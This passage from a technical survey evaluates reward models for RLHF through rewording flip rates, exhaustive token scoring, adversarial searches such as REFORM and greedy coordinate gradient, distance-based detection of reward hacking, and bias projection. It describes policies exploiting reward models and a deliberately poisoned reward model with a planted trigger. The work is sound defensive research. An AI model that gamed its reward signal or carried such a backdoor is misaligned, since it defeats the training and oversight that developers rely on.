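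The researchers claim that MRMBench predicts how well a reward model will train a policy. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 examples, then used each to train the same policy with PPO. For every dimension, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy on the hard version of the benchmark and the trained policy's win rate was above 0.8. But the ten reward models differed only in size and amount of data. More data would tend to improve both accuracy and win rate, so almost any reasonable measure of a reward model might show a strong correlation. Comparing reward models with similar overall accuracy but different strengths would be a harder test.

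The team also used the labelled responses to decide when to trust a score. They grouped the internal vectors for each quality into clusters and measured how far a new response lay from the nearest cluster centre. During PPO, they discarded responses beyond a set distance. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. These win rates come from a single training seed.

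## Changing the wording and searching for inputs the model scores wrongly

A scalar reward model always ranks the same two responses the same way, but the order may reverse if someone rewords them. Testers can reword many inputs and count how often this happens. They can also search for inputs that get a badly wrong score.

### Counting flips

The flip rate counts every pair whose predicted winner changes, whether or not the model ranked that pair correctly at first. Suppose a reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly. On reworded versions of the same pairs, it gets 100 of those 800 wrong and 60 of the other 200 right. Its flip rate is 16%, because 160 predictions changed, but its accuracy falls by only 4 percentage points.

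Researchers define the flip rate in different ways. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts only pairs that the model first ranked correctly, which would give 12.5% in this example. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests reward models that adapt to a particular user. It reverses the user's example preferences, so the model's prediction should change too, and a high flip rate is good.

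To calculate a flip rate, a tester needs to know that the rewording hasn't changed which response is better, but not which one it is. With a scalar model, the rewording causes every flip, whereas some of a generative judge's flips may be due to chance.

### Confirming that the better response is still better

To build a test set, a tester takes existing preference pairs and alters them. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, made 28 kinds of change to pairs from RewardBench. They fall into three groups:

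- changes from fixed templates, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of a text or spaces around punctuation
- changes that imitate everyday variation, such as paraphrases by a language model, typing errors, or translation into Spanish and back
- changes for one subject, such as renaming the variables in a computer program

Most of these changes alter both responses in the same way. Extra quotation marks arguably make a response worse, so a lower score could be reasonable, but the ranking of the two responses should stay the same.

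A flip counts as an error only if the better response is still better after the change. If rewording reverses the true order in 3% of pairs, a perfect reward model will have a flip rate of 3%.

Automatic checks can't rule this out. For some changes, Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and altered texts, measured by comparing vectors that represent their meaning. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of measure to find prompts that look alike but need different answers, choosing pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. In one pair, one prompt asks for the primary colours in the subtractive colour model and the other asks for those in the additive model. The two teams used different models to produce the vectors, so their thresholds aren't directly comparable, but a high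 similarity doesn't guarantee the same meaning.

Some changes are debatable as tests even if the content stays the same. Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of correct programs and "# good" to every line of incorrect ones. The programs run as before, but misleading comments make code worse. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* attaches a warning of possible harm to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. Someone who believed these labels might reasonably change their choice.

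People therefore need to compare the altered responses, ideally without seeing the originals or the old label. They also need to check a fairly large sample, because even if annotators find no reversals in 100 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks of the changes that relied on language models, so their results for paraphrases are less certain than those for simple templates.

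### How far accuracy falls after rewording

Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones, all ranked near the top of RewardBench. Changing the inputs lowered the accuracy of both kinds, and large models were no more robust than small ones. Some of the more adversarial changes pushed accuracy below chance.

RewardBench's mathematics pairs are flawed because a scorer could get every one right by looking only at the format. The correct response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong response puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so at least a fifth of its rankings must have depended on the format.

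The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. This is a good reason not to choose between leading models by their RewardBench scores alone. But small changes can easily reorder seven models with similar original accuracy, so the new order isn't necessarily more reliable.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. For a response $y$ with human rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$, the training loss was

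$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term rewards agreement with people and the second rewards stability. With $\alpha=10$, the results were as follows.

| RewardBench category | Standard model, original | Standard model, altered | Stability-trained model, original | Stability-trained model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
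| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that stability training roughly halved the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. The drop also shrank on Safety, but the stability-trained model was less accurate on both the original and the altered inputs. A tester should therefore report both accuracies as well as the difference between them. In the three categories other than Safety, the stability-trained model was more accurate on altered inputs, even though its training included only paraphrases and most of the test changes were of other kinds.

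The stability-trained model also selected better responses, winning up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model when used for best-of-64 sampling and for choosing responses to train on. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the training paraphrases, judged these comparisons, and Wu and colleagues didn't repeat them with human judges. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the benchmark to compare other training methods on several base models.

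### Which changes of tone cause errors

Rewriting can also show which features of a text affect its score. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, with 435 million parameters. Its training data included Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. The team had a language model rewrite a random 1% of those pairs, changing their tone but not their meaning.

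The reward model agreed with the human labels on 74% of the original pairs and 71% of the rewritten ones. A random sample of about 1,600 pairs has a margin of error of around 2 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts before and after rewriting for features such as eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues used logistic regression to relate changes in these labels to new errors, leaving out texts whose helpfulness or harmlessness label had changed. Only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new error were 13% higher when the preferred response became less positive, and 12% higher when the rejected response became more positive. (The paper's text describes the second effect as a change in the chosen response, but its formula uses the rejected one.) These effects are small. If 10% of pairs would otherwise have become errors, a 13%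 increase in the odds raises this to 11.2%.

Many of the pairs were also nearly tied. GPT-4 Turbo detected no overall difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them, and the reward model often gave both responses similar scores. A trivial change can reverse the model's preference in such a pair, and the error may matter little. Testers should therefore report flip rates separately for pairs with small and large score differences, because reversing a predicted preference of 95% is far more serious than reversing one of 52%.

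### Prompts that should and shouldn't change the ranking

A reward model that ignored the prompt would never change its ranking when someone reworded the prompt. Testers therefore also need changes that should alter the ranking, as with Chen and colleagues' edits to scientific claims.

Shen and colleagues' contrast-instruction test is an early example. It takes two similar prompts with different correct answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM, and calculates two measures.

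- Response consistency is how often the reward model scores the right answer to a prompt above the answer to the other prompt.
- Instruction consistency is how often an answer scores higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt.

The test uses datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where chance is 50%. People scored 82.8% and 81.7%, although these figures come from the majority votes of three of the researchers on 100 examples. The reward models were 75.6% accurate on ordinary test pairs, so measuring ordinary accuracy did not reveal their inconsistency.

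Response consistency is the fairer of the two measures. Instruction consistency compares scores across prompts, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can make a model fail even if it ranks the responses to each prompt correctly.

Shen and colleagues then tested the effect on a trained policy. They fine-tuned a reward model on contrast examples made from Stack Exchange questions, then trained one policy with it and another with the standard reward model. On 500 questions, human raters preferred the answer from the policy trained with the fine-tuned model 42.2% of the time and the other policy's answer 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. Average usefulness was 57.8%, against 50.9% with the standard model, a statistically significant difference, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed. However, they trained only one policy of each kind, and the extra examples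 may also have improved the reward model in ways unrelated to consistency.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) combines both kinds of test. For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, language models write four responses in different styles. For example, the responses to a task about defining armed robbery include a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. A language model then writes four prompts, each making a different response the best choice, and paraphrases each prompt twice. A good reward model should change its ranking of the responses between the four prompts but keep it across the three phrasings of each prompt.

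Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which all three phrasings produce the same order of the four responses. Random rankings would agree in only one case in 576, or 0.2%. Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations, including these:

| Model and method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
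| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranks all four together | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of answering "yes" to whether a response is good | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, rates each response from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rates each response from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

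A scorer that ignored the prompt would get 100% for consistency, 50% for pairwise accuracy and 25% for best-of-four accuracy, because each response is the right choice for one of the four requests. The consistency figures therefore mean little without the accuracies. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's ratings were more consistent than its rankings but not much more accurate than such a scorer's.

The scalar model was as accurate as the best generative judge and far more consistent. Zhou and Li think the judges that rank all four responses together are unstable because it is difficult to choose among 24 possible orders. Position bias may also contribute. Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before showing them to these judges, and if the shuffle differed between phrasings, the order of the responses could have changed the ranking even when the wording made no difference.

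Even for the scalar model, rewording the prompt changed the ranking in 42% of cases. Some of these changes may not affect best-of-n sampling, which still returns the same response if only the third and fourth responses swap places. A developer who uses it should therefore also measure how often the top response changes. Some paraphrases may also have altered the request, although Zhou and Li filtered them by vector similarity, with a threshold of 0.70, and manually inspected a random 20% of the tasks.

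### Scoring every one-token answer

A reward model can have a low average flip rate and still fail severely on rare inputs. One of the models in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* had a backdoor, a planted trigger that corrupts its scores. Adding the trigger reversed 92.5% of the rankings the model had got right. Ordinary paraphrases would almost never contain the trigger, so a tester who used only those would miss the problem.

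Searches look for the worst cases directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested every possible response by limiting responses to a single token, which is a word, part of a word or symbol. They paired the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with every token in a reward model's vocabulary, scored each pair and examined the highest and lowest scorers. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

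They did this for ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench. The lists differed widely, partly because the reward models were built on different base models. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The first model's lowest-scoring entries were mainly slurs and words for violence, while the second's were mainly fragments of computer code.

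**Prompt framing.** Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. The "worst" ranking was not simply the reverse of the "best" ranking. Answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both prompts, and many tokens scored badly on both. Much of this is reasonable, since "depends" is an acceptable answer to either prompt and a fragment of code is a poor one.

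A more worrying result is that, for "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal individually. Christian and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that asking annotators which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses.

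The models tended to score common words higher than rare ones. Positive words are also more common in English, so the team repeated the analysis controlling for sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models significantly favoured common words.

| Prompt | Without the control | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

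Sentiment accounts for most of the effect on the "best" prompt but not on the "worst" one. Common words may sometimes make better answers because more people understand them. Still, a reward model that favours common words for their own sake would push a policy towards bland writing.

**Identity groups.** Words for minority groups, including "homosexuals", were among the lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest thing" prompt. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words occur disproportionately in the unsafe responses that annotators reject, and that reward models therefore learn to penalise the words themselves.

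The team compared the scores with rankings from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons between people, things and concepts. Users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures. A group of people is an odd answer to this prompt, so a low score alone doesn't prove bias. Comparing terms for different groups in otherwise identical responses would give stronger evidence.

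Trying every response quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers. To search longer answers, Christian and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to find promising replacements.

The first of the two models above gave the single token "LOVE" a score of 4.6 as an answer for the greatest thing ever. In the search, the same word scored 9.0 when it was placed between the asterisks that mark bold text. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference predicts that the version with asterisks would be preferred 99% of the time. In a search for longer answers about the "best thing", one of the top results contained the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

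Christian and colleagues tried every one-token answer to a given prompt, so they can show which failures exist among those answers and which don't. Their searches for longer answers show only that some failures exist. A policy may never produce the strings these searches find, especially if a KL penalty keeps it close to ordinary text.

### Using a reward model to find its own errors

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method for finding text that a language model might plausibly write but that the reward model scores wrongly. REFORM uses the reward model's scores to steer the writing, then retrains the reward model on the errors it finds.

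1. Train one language model to write responses that people would prefer, and another, on reversed labels, to write responses that people would reject.
2. At each step, take the first model's five likeliest next tokens and choose one that lowers the reward, while also favouring likely tokens to keep the text readable. This should produce a good response with a low score.
3. Do the opposite with the second model, choosing tokens that raise the reward, to produce a bad response with a high score.
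4. Keep a new good response if it scores below the original rejected response. Keep a new bad response if it scores above the original preferred one.
5. Add these responses to the training data with the correct labels, and train the reward model again from scratch.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier research had found that these pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. They used two public datasets that emphasise safety. Asking a language model to alter responses, either at random or by changing named attributes, also found bad responses with high scores. This method was much less successful at finding good responses with low scores.

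In one example, a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank. The search produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, which the reward model scored at −1.2, while it scored a response describing how to carry out the attack at 2.1. This is a serious error if harmlessness is all that matters. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked only how harmful the new responses were, so even garbled refusals could count as good. People should check such examples before a developer trains on them.

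To test the retrained models, the team padded responses with extra words and repeated, misspelt or capitalised harmful words. On average, these changes lowered accuracy less in the retrained models than in the original ones, although the results for capitalisation were slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these are net differences of three and nine pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

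Retraining from scratch was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new examples alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely above chance. Correcting known errors this way can therefore ruin the model's other judgements.

Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds examples of errors but not the reasons for them, and that it can't find every error. When they considered ten or more candidate tokens at each step instead of five, they found more bad responses with high scores, but the text became harder to read.

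### Estimating how common a discovered failure is

A search can't show how often a reward model fails, because it deliberately looks for inputs the model scores wrongly. Suppose an algorithm tries 10,000 edits on each of 100 responses and, for 90 of them, finds at least one edit that makes the model score the response wrongly. That 90% success rate could come from just one such edit among the 10,000 tried on each of those 90 responses. If the search finds nothing, the reward model may be sound or the algorithm may be too weak to find the errors, unless the algorithm has tried every possibility.

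A flip rate estimates how often the model's preference reverses, but only for the kinds of pairs and changes tested. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs flip after paraphrasing, the flip rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. That margin doesn't cover typing errors, a different paraphrasing model or the responses that a policy will produce later in training.

Testers can search for inputs the model scores wrongly to decide which wording changes to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) explains a reward model's preferences and checks the explanations by editing the responses. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it identified six patterns that might earn undeserved reward, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty stated in numbers. A tester could add one of these patterns to a random sample of the policy's responses, ask people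 whether the change improved them, and count how often the reward model's ranking changes. Repeating the count on responses from later in training would show whether the policy has begun to produce the pattern without any editing.

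## Testing the model's internal representations

Rewording tests use only a reward model's inputs and scores. A tester who has the model's weights can also examine the internal vectors that produce the scores. In its most literal sense, "reward manifold" means the geometry of these vectors.

### The score as a linear readout

The last layer of a standard scalar reward model multiplies the final hidden vector $h$, which usually has thousands of coordinates, by a fixed vector of weights $w$:

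$$r(x,y)=w^\top h(x,y)=\|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, also covers multi-score and gated models.

The difference between two scores is $w^\top(h_1-h_2)$, so moving a response's hidden vector at right angles to $w$ leaves its score unchanged. Properties such as length often correspond roughly to directions in this space. If $p$ is a unit vector pointing from short responses to long ones, each unit of movement along $p$ adds $w^\top p$ to the score. Suppose the hidden vector had only two coordinates, correctness and length, with weights of 2 and 0.5. A short correct answer at (1, 0) would score 2, but a long and partly correct one at (0.5, 3) would score 2.5. MRMBench's probes test whether the hidden vector contains information about a quality, but measuring how much that quality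 affects the score requires $w^\top p$.

Preference pairs constrain the scores only for the kinds of response they contain. If the training responses hardly differ in some direction, the model can give that direction almost any weight without increasing its loss. A policy that varies its responses in that direction will get arbitrary scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies an idealised version of this problem, in which the learned reward is exactly right on a small subspace of familiar features and wrong only outside it. Real reward models also make mistakes on familiar responses, so a tester has to look for both kinds of error.

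### Distance from familiar responses

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses distance to detect when a policy has begun to exploit a reward model. The paper's reward model compresses each hidden vector to 128 or 256 numbers. Training pushes the compressed vector to predict human preferences while carrying little other information about the text. A small nonlinear network then computes the score from the compressed vector.

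The team measures how far a response's compressed vector $s$ lies from those of the starting policy's responses, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

A shift of a given size produces a larger distance in a direction where ordinary responses vary less. If their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second.

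If the starting policy's vectors are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. Miao and colleagues flag a response if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With 128 dimensions, a typical response has a distance of about 11 and the cutoff is about 13. They call the share of flagged responses the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

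The 1% is approximate. To make the data closer to normal, the team drops samples outside a high-probability region. If this removes some of the starting policy's unusual responses, the estimated spread will be too small and the test will flag too many ordinary responses.

Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and examined their responses on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as exploiting the reward model if it was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. These responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policies' other responses. Euclidean and cosine distances didn't clearly separate the two groups.

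When a policy was trained against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The policy's win rate against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-4, fell in the later stages of training. Using MOP to decide when to stop produced a better policy than training to the end or training with a KL penalty. MOP is therefore a promising way to detect overoptimisation, but the team had no measure of true quality to compare it with, and GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the win rates. The labels also cover only three familiar faults, so the results don't show whether MOP would rise if a policy learned to give fluent but false answers.

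A rise in MOP is more informative than a flag on a single response. Suppose 1% of responses exploit the reward model, and the test flags all of them along with 1% of the rest. About half of the flagged responses would then be harmless.

The outlier check also depends on the compression, because outliers in a standard reward model's vectors didn't reliably coincide with the responses that GPT-4 had labelled. A developer can still score responses with a standard model and train a compressed one as a monitor, as Miao and colleagues did to track policies trained on standard reward models.

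They also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. To justify this, they treat the reward as linear and suppose that the true weights lie in a region around the fitted weights $\hat w$, with a size set by a constant $c$. The lowest score consistent with that region is

$$\hat w^\top h-c\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

The penalty is largest where the data constrain the weights least. It becomes the Mahalanobis distance when measured from $\mu$ instead of zero. The argument assumes a linear readout, which their reward model doesn't have, and treats the two responses in each preference pair as independent, although they share a prompt. A low MOP is weaker evidence once a developer uses this penalty, just as passing a consistency test is weaker evidence when a judge was trained to pass it.

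### Projecting out length, uncertainty and position

Distance can't reveal a bias that affects ordinary responses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for the direction of a particular bias and remove it. For length, they took mathematics problems and compared the average hidden vector of long correct answers with that of short correct ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction $p$. They then replace each hidden vector with

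$$h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes everything along $p$. With a linear readout, this has the same effect as changing the weights:

$$w^\top\big(h-(p^\top h)p\big)=\big(w-(w^\top p)p\big)^\top h$$

*HARVE* (2026) also corrects reward models by editing the weights. Neither method retrains the model.

Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones that do well on benchmarks. The table shows three biases, in percentage points, before and after projection.

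- The length gap is the accuracy when the correct answer is long minus the accuracy when it is short.
- The hedging penalty is the fall in accuracy when the correct answer begins with an expression of doubt, averaged over four datasets.
- The position spread is the standard deviation of accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics as the correct option moves from A to D within the question.

| Reward model | Length gap | Hedging penalty | Position spread |
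|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 27.7 → 4.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 10.8 → 7.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 7.6 → 7.7 |

**Length.** Only DeBERTa favoured long answers. The recent models penalised them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the usual bias towards length. Projection closed most of the gap between short and long answers in every model except Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa became consistent across lengths but could not tell right answers from wrong ones, since it ranked the correct answer first only 46% of the time with short answers and 47% with long ones.

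Projecting out a direction found on one kind of question can also have an unwanted effect on another. On RewardBench 2, projecting out the length direction found on the mathematics problems cut the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The projection had corrected AllenAI-Llama-8B's penalty on long mathematics answers, but on RewardBench 2, which is more varied, the model already tended to score longer responses higher.

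**Uncertainty.** Projection succeeded most clearly with expressions of doubt, removing nearly all of the penalty for them in the recent models. Models still preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one when they could rank the plain answers correctly, but usually preferred the hedged version when they couldn't. There were exceptions, such as Skywork-Qwen-8B, which still chose the direct version 61% of the time on the mathematics questions it got wrong.

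Removing a whole direction can also remove useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues ended responses with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. They calculated the correlation between the confidence level a model scored highest and whether it could pick the right answer. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. With a projection strength of $\alpha=0.5$, Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation stayed at 0.35, so a developer needs labelled answers to choose the strength.

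**Position.** Fein and colleagues class position among the biases that projection reduces, but the table supports this clearly only for DeBERTa. They also tested whether a classifier could still identify the position from the hidden vectors after they removed one direction. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.524, close to chance, while the position spread fell by only 1.4 points. The comparison is rough because the classifier test used a different method to find the direction. Still, it suggests that removing the most easily detected trace of a property may leave most of its influence on the score.

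Projection worked poorly on the bias toward agreeing with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could otherwise get right, the five models accepted the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. On one set of reasoning tasks, projection cut the share of wrong suggestions that Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also cut the share of correct suggestions accepted, from 57.0% to 16.8%. A single direction didn't separate the cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong.

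**Writing style.** Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend on which language model a response sounds like. They measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with the others in a group of ten, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for one combination. Fein and colleagues consider this bias too complex to capture with a single direction, because style is mixed up with content.

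Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-n sampling on new mathematics problems, with 64 responses each, it raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of that increase came from DeBERTa. The recent models' scores had almost no correlation with length on these problems even before the direction was removed.

Best-of-n sampling compares responses to the same prompt, so a tester measuring length bias for it should calculate the correlation between length and score separately for each prompt. In the same experiments, an existing correction method that adjusts for the overall relation between length and score cut the average correlation across pooled prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was still 0.116, compared with 0.035 after projection.

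### Sparse autoencoders and unstable features

A single direction is too crude if a model stores many properties in overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting a hidden vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term penalises errors in reconstructing $h$ and the second keeps most features at zero. *SAFER* (2025) uses such features to study how a reward model scores safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so a developer can trace each score to a few features.

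*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses autoencoders to study why scores change when they shouldn't. The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features each on four reward models, mainly using vectors from the 12th layer. They altered preference pairs by paraphrasing the responses, attaching misleading remarks or adding a planted trigger, and kept only the cases where the change reversed a correct ranking.

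For each feature $j$, they average its activation over the words of a response and calculate how much the two responses differ:

$$d_j=\big|z_j(x,y_c)-z_j(x,y_r)\big|$$

A feature is unstable if the average of $d_j$ changes by more than a set threshold when the inputs are altered. Suppose a feature's activations are 0.2 for the better response and 0.1 for the worse one, and altering the inputs changes them to 1.5 and 0.2. Then $d_j$ rises from 0.1 to 1.3. If the average rises by the same amount, the feature is unstable at a threshold of 1.

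The definition misses features whose activations swap between the two responses. If the activations go from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, $d_j$ is 1 both times, so the feature counts as stable even though it is now active on the other response. To choose which features to suppress, the researchers instead compare average activation before and after the change. This measure would also miss an exact swap, because it averages over both responses.

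A small classifier learned to tell the original pairs from the altered ones, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. It detected paraphrases in safety-related pairs with 94.6% accuracy from the autoencoder's features and 50.9% from the raw hidden vectors, using Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B. For attached remarks, the figures were 93.9% and 68.9%.

The autoencoder's learned features may not explain the whole gap. The raw-vector classifier received one average over all the words in a response, which can hide information about individual words. The autoencoder applies ReLU to each word's vector before averaging, which preserves some of that information. A fairer comparison would include an untrained network that also applies ReLU to each word's vector before averaging.

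A classifier can also score highly without detecting errors. In every altered pair in the test, the ranking had been reversed, so a classifier that detected only signs of rewriting would do just as well. When a different language model wrote the paraphrases, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. Adding altered pairs whose ranking stayed correct would show whether the classifier detects reversals or only edits.

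By construction, the unmodified models rank all the original pairs correctly and all the altered pairs wrongly. The researchers tried two ways of restoring the correct ranking. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activation rises most after the alteration. Residual correction adds to the score an adjustment based on all the features, which is trained to restore the ranking of altered pairs while staying near zero on the originals.

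| Reward model and change | Steering: originals correct | Steering: altered correct | Residual correction: originals correct | Residual correction: altered correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrases | 85.8% | 29.5% | 93.8% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, attached remarks | 83.9% | 25.2% | 96.1% | 81.3% |
| Deliberately poisoned model, planted trigger | 95.6% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 21.3% |

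Neither method worked well on all three changes, so a developer would need to know what kind of failure to expect. Residual correction also restored fewer rankings when the remarks were newly worded, 68.7% instead of 81.3%.

The researchers probably did not find the features responsible for the paraphrase errors. In the poisoned model, suppressing the selected features restored 35.4% of rankings, while suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8%. The search for paraphrases stopped as soon as the ranking reversed, so many of these pairs were probably close to a tie, and almost any disturbance could reverse them again. For the planted trigger, suppressing the selected features restored 95.1% of rankings, compared with 14.1% for random features, which is strong evidence that the selected features caused the error.

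### Well-organised vectors and wrong preferences

A measure based only on a reward model's hidden vectors cannot show which responses the model prefers. Reversing the sign of $w$ in a linear reward model reverses every preference but leaves the vectors unchanged, along with their distances, clusters and features. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) uses one such measure, the average angle between the vectors of chosen and rejected responses. A wide angle means that the model distinguishes between them, but the angle would be just as wide if the model preferred the rejected ones.

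Smoothness is no better as evidence. For any two responses,

$$|r_1-r_2|\le\|w\|\,\|h_1-h_2\|$$

so responses with nearby vectors get similar scores under every linear readout, whether those scores are right or wrong. Suppose annotators consistently preferred flattering answers. The reward model could then represent flattery with a stable feature and give it a high weight. Flattering responses would be close to the training data, and paraphrasing them would change little.

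Projection and the other correction methods depend on failures that someone has already found. *HARVE*, for example, estimates its directions only from examples where the reward model preferred the worse response. A stricter test would leave one kind of failure out of the fitting and check whether the method still catches it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* partly did this by using new remarks and a different paraphrasing model, but these were new versions of familiar changes.

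Human comparisons can show whether distance predicts errors. A tester can sort a policy's responses into bands by how far they are from the starting policy's responses, ask people to compare pairs within each band, and calculate the reward model's accuracy in each. If accuracy is 75% in the nearest band and 55% in the furthest, distance is a useful warning for that reward model and policy. With 400 pairs per band, each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a 20-point gap would be clear. If accuracy is about the same in every band, a large distance means only that a response is unusual.

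## Retraining with new seeds, resampled data and different base models

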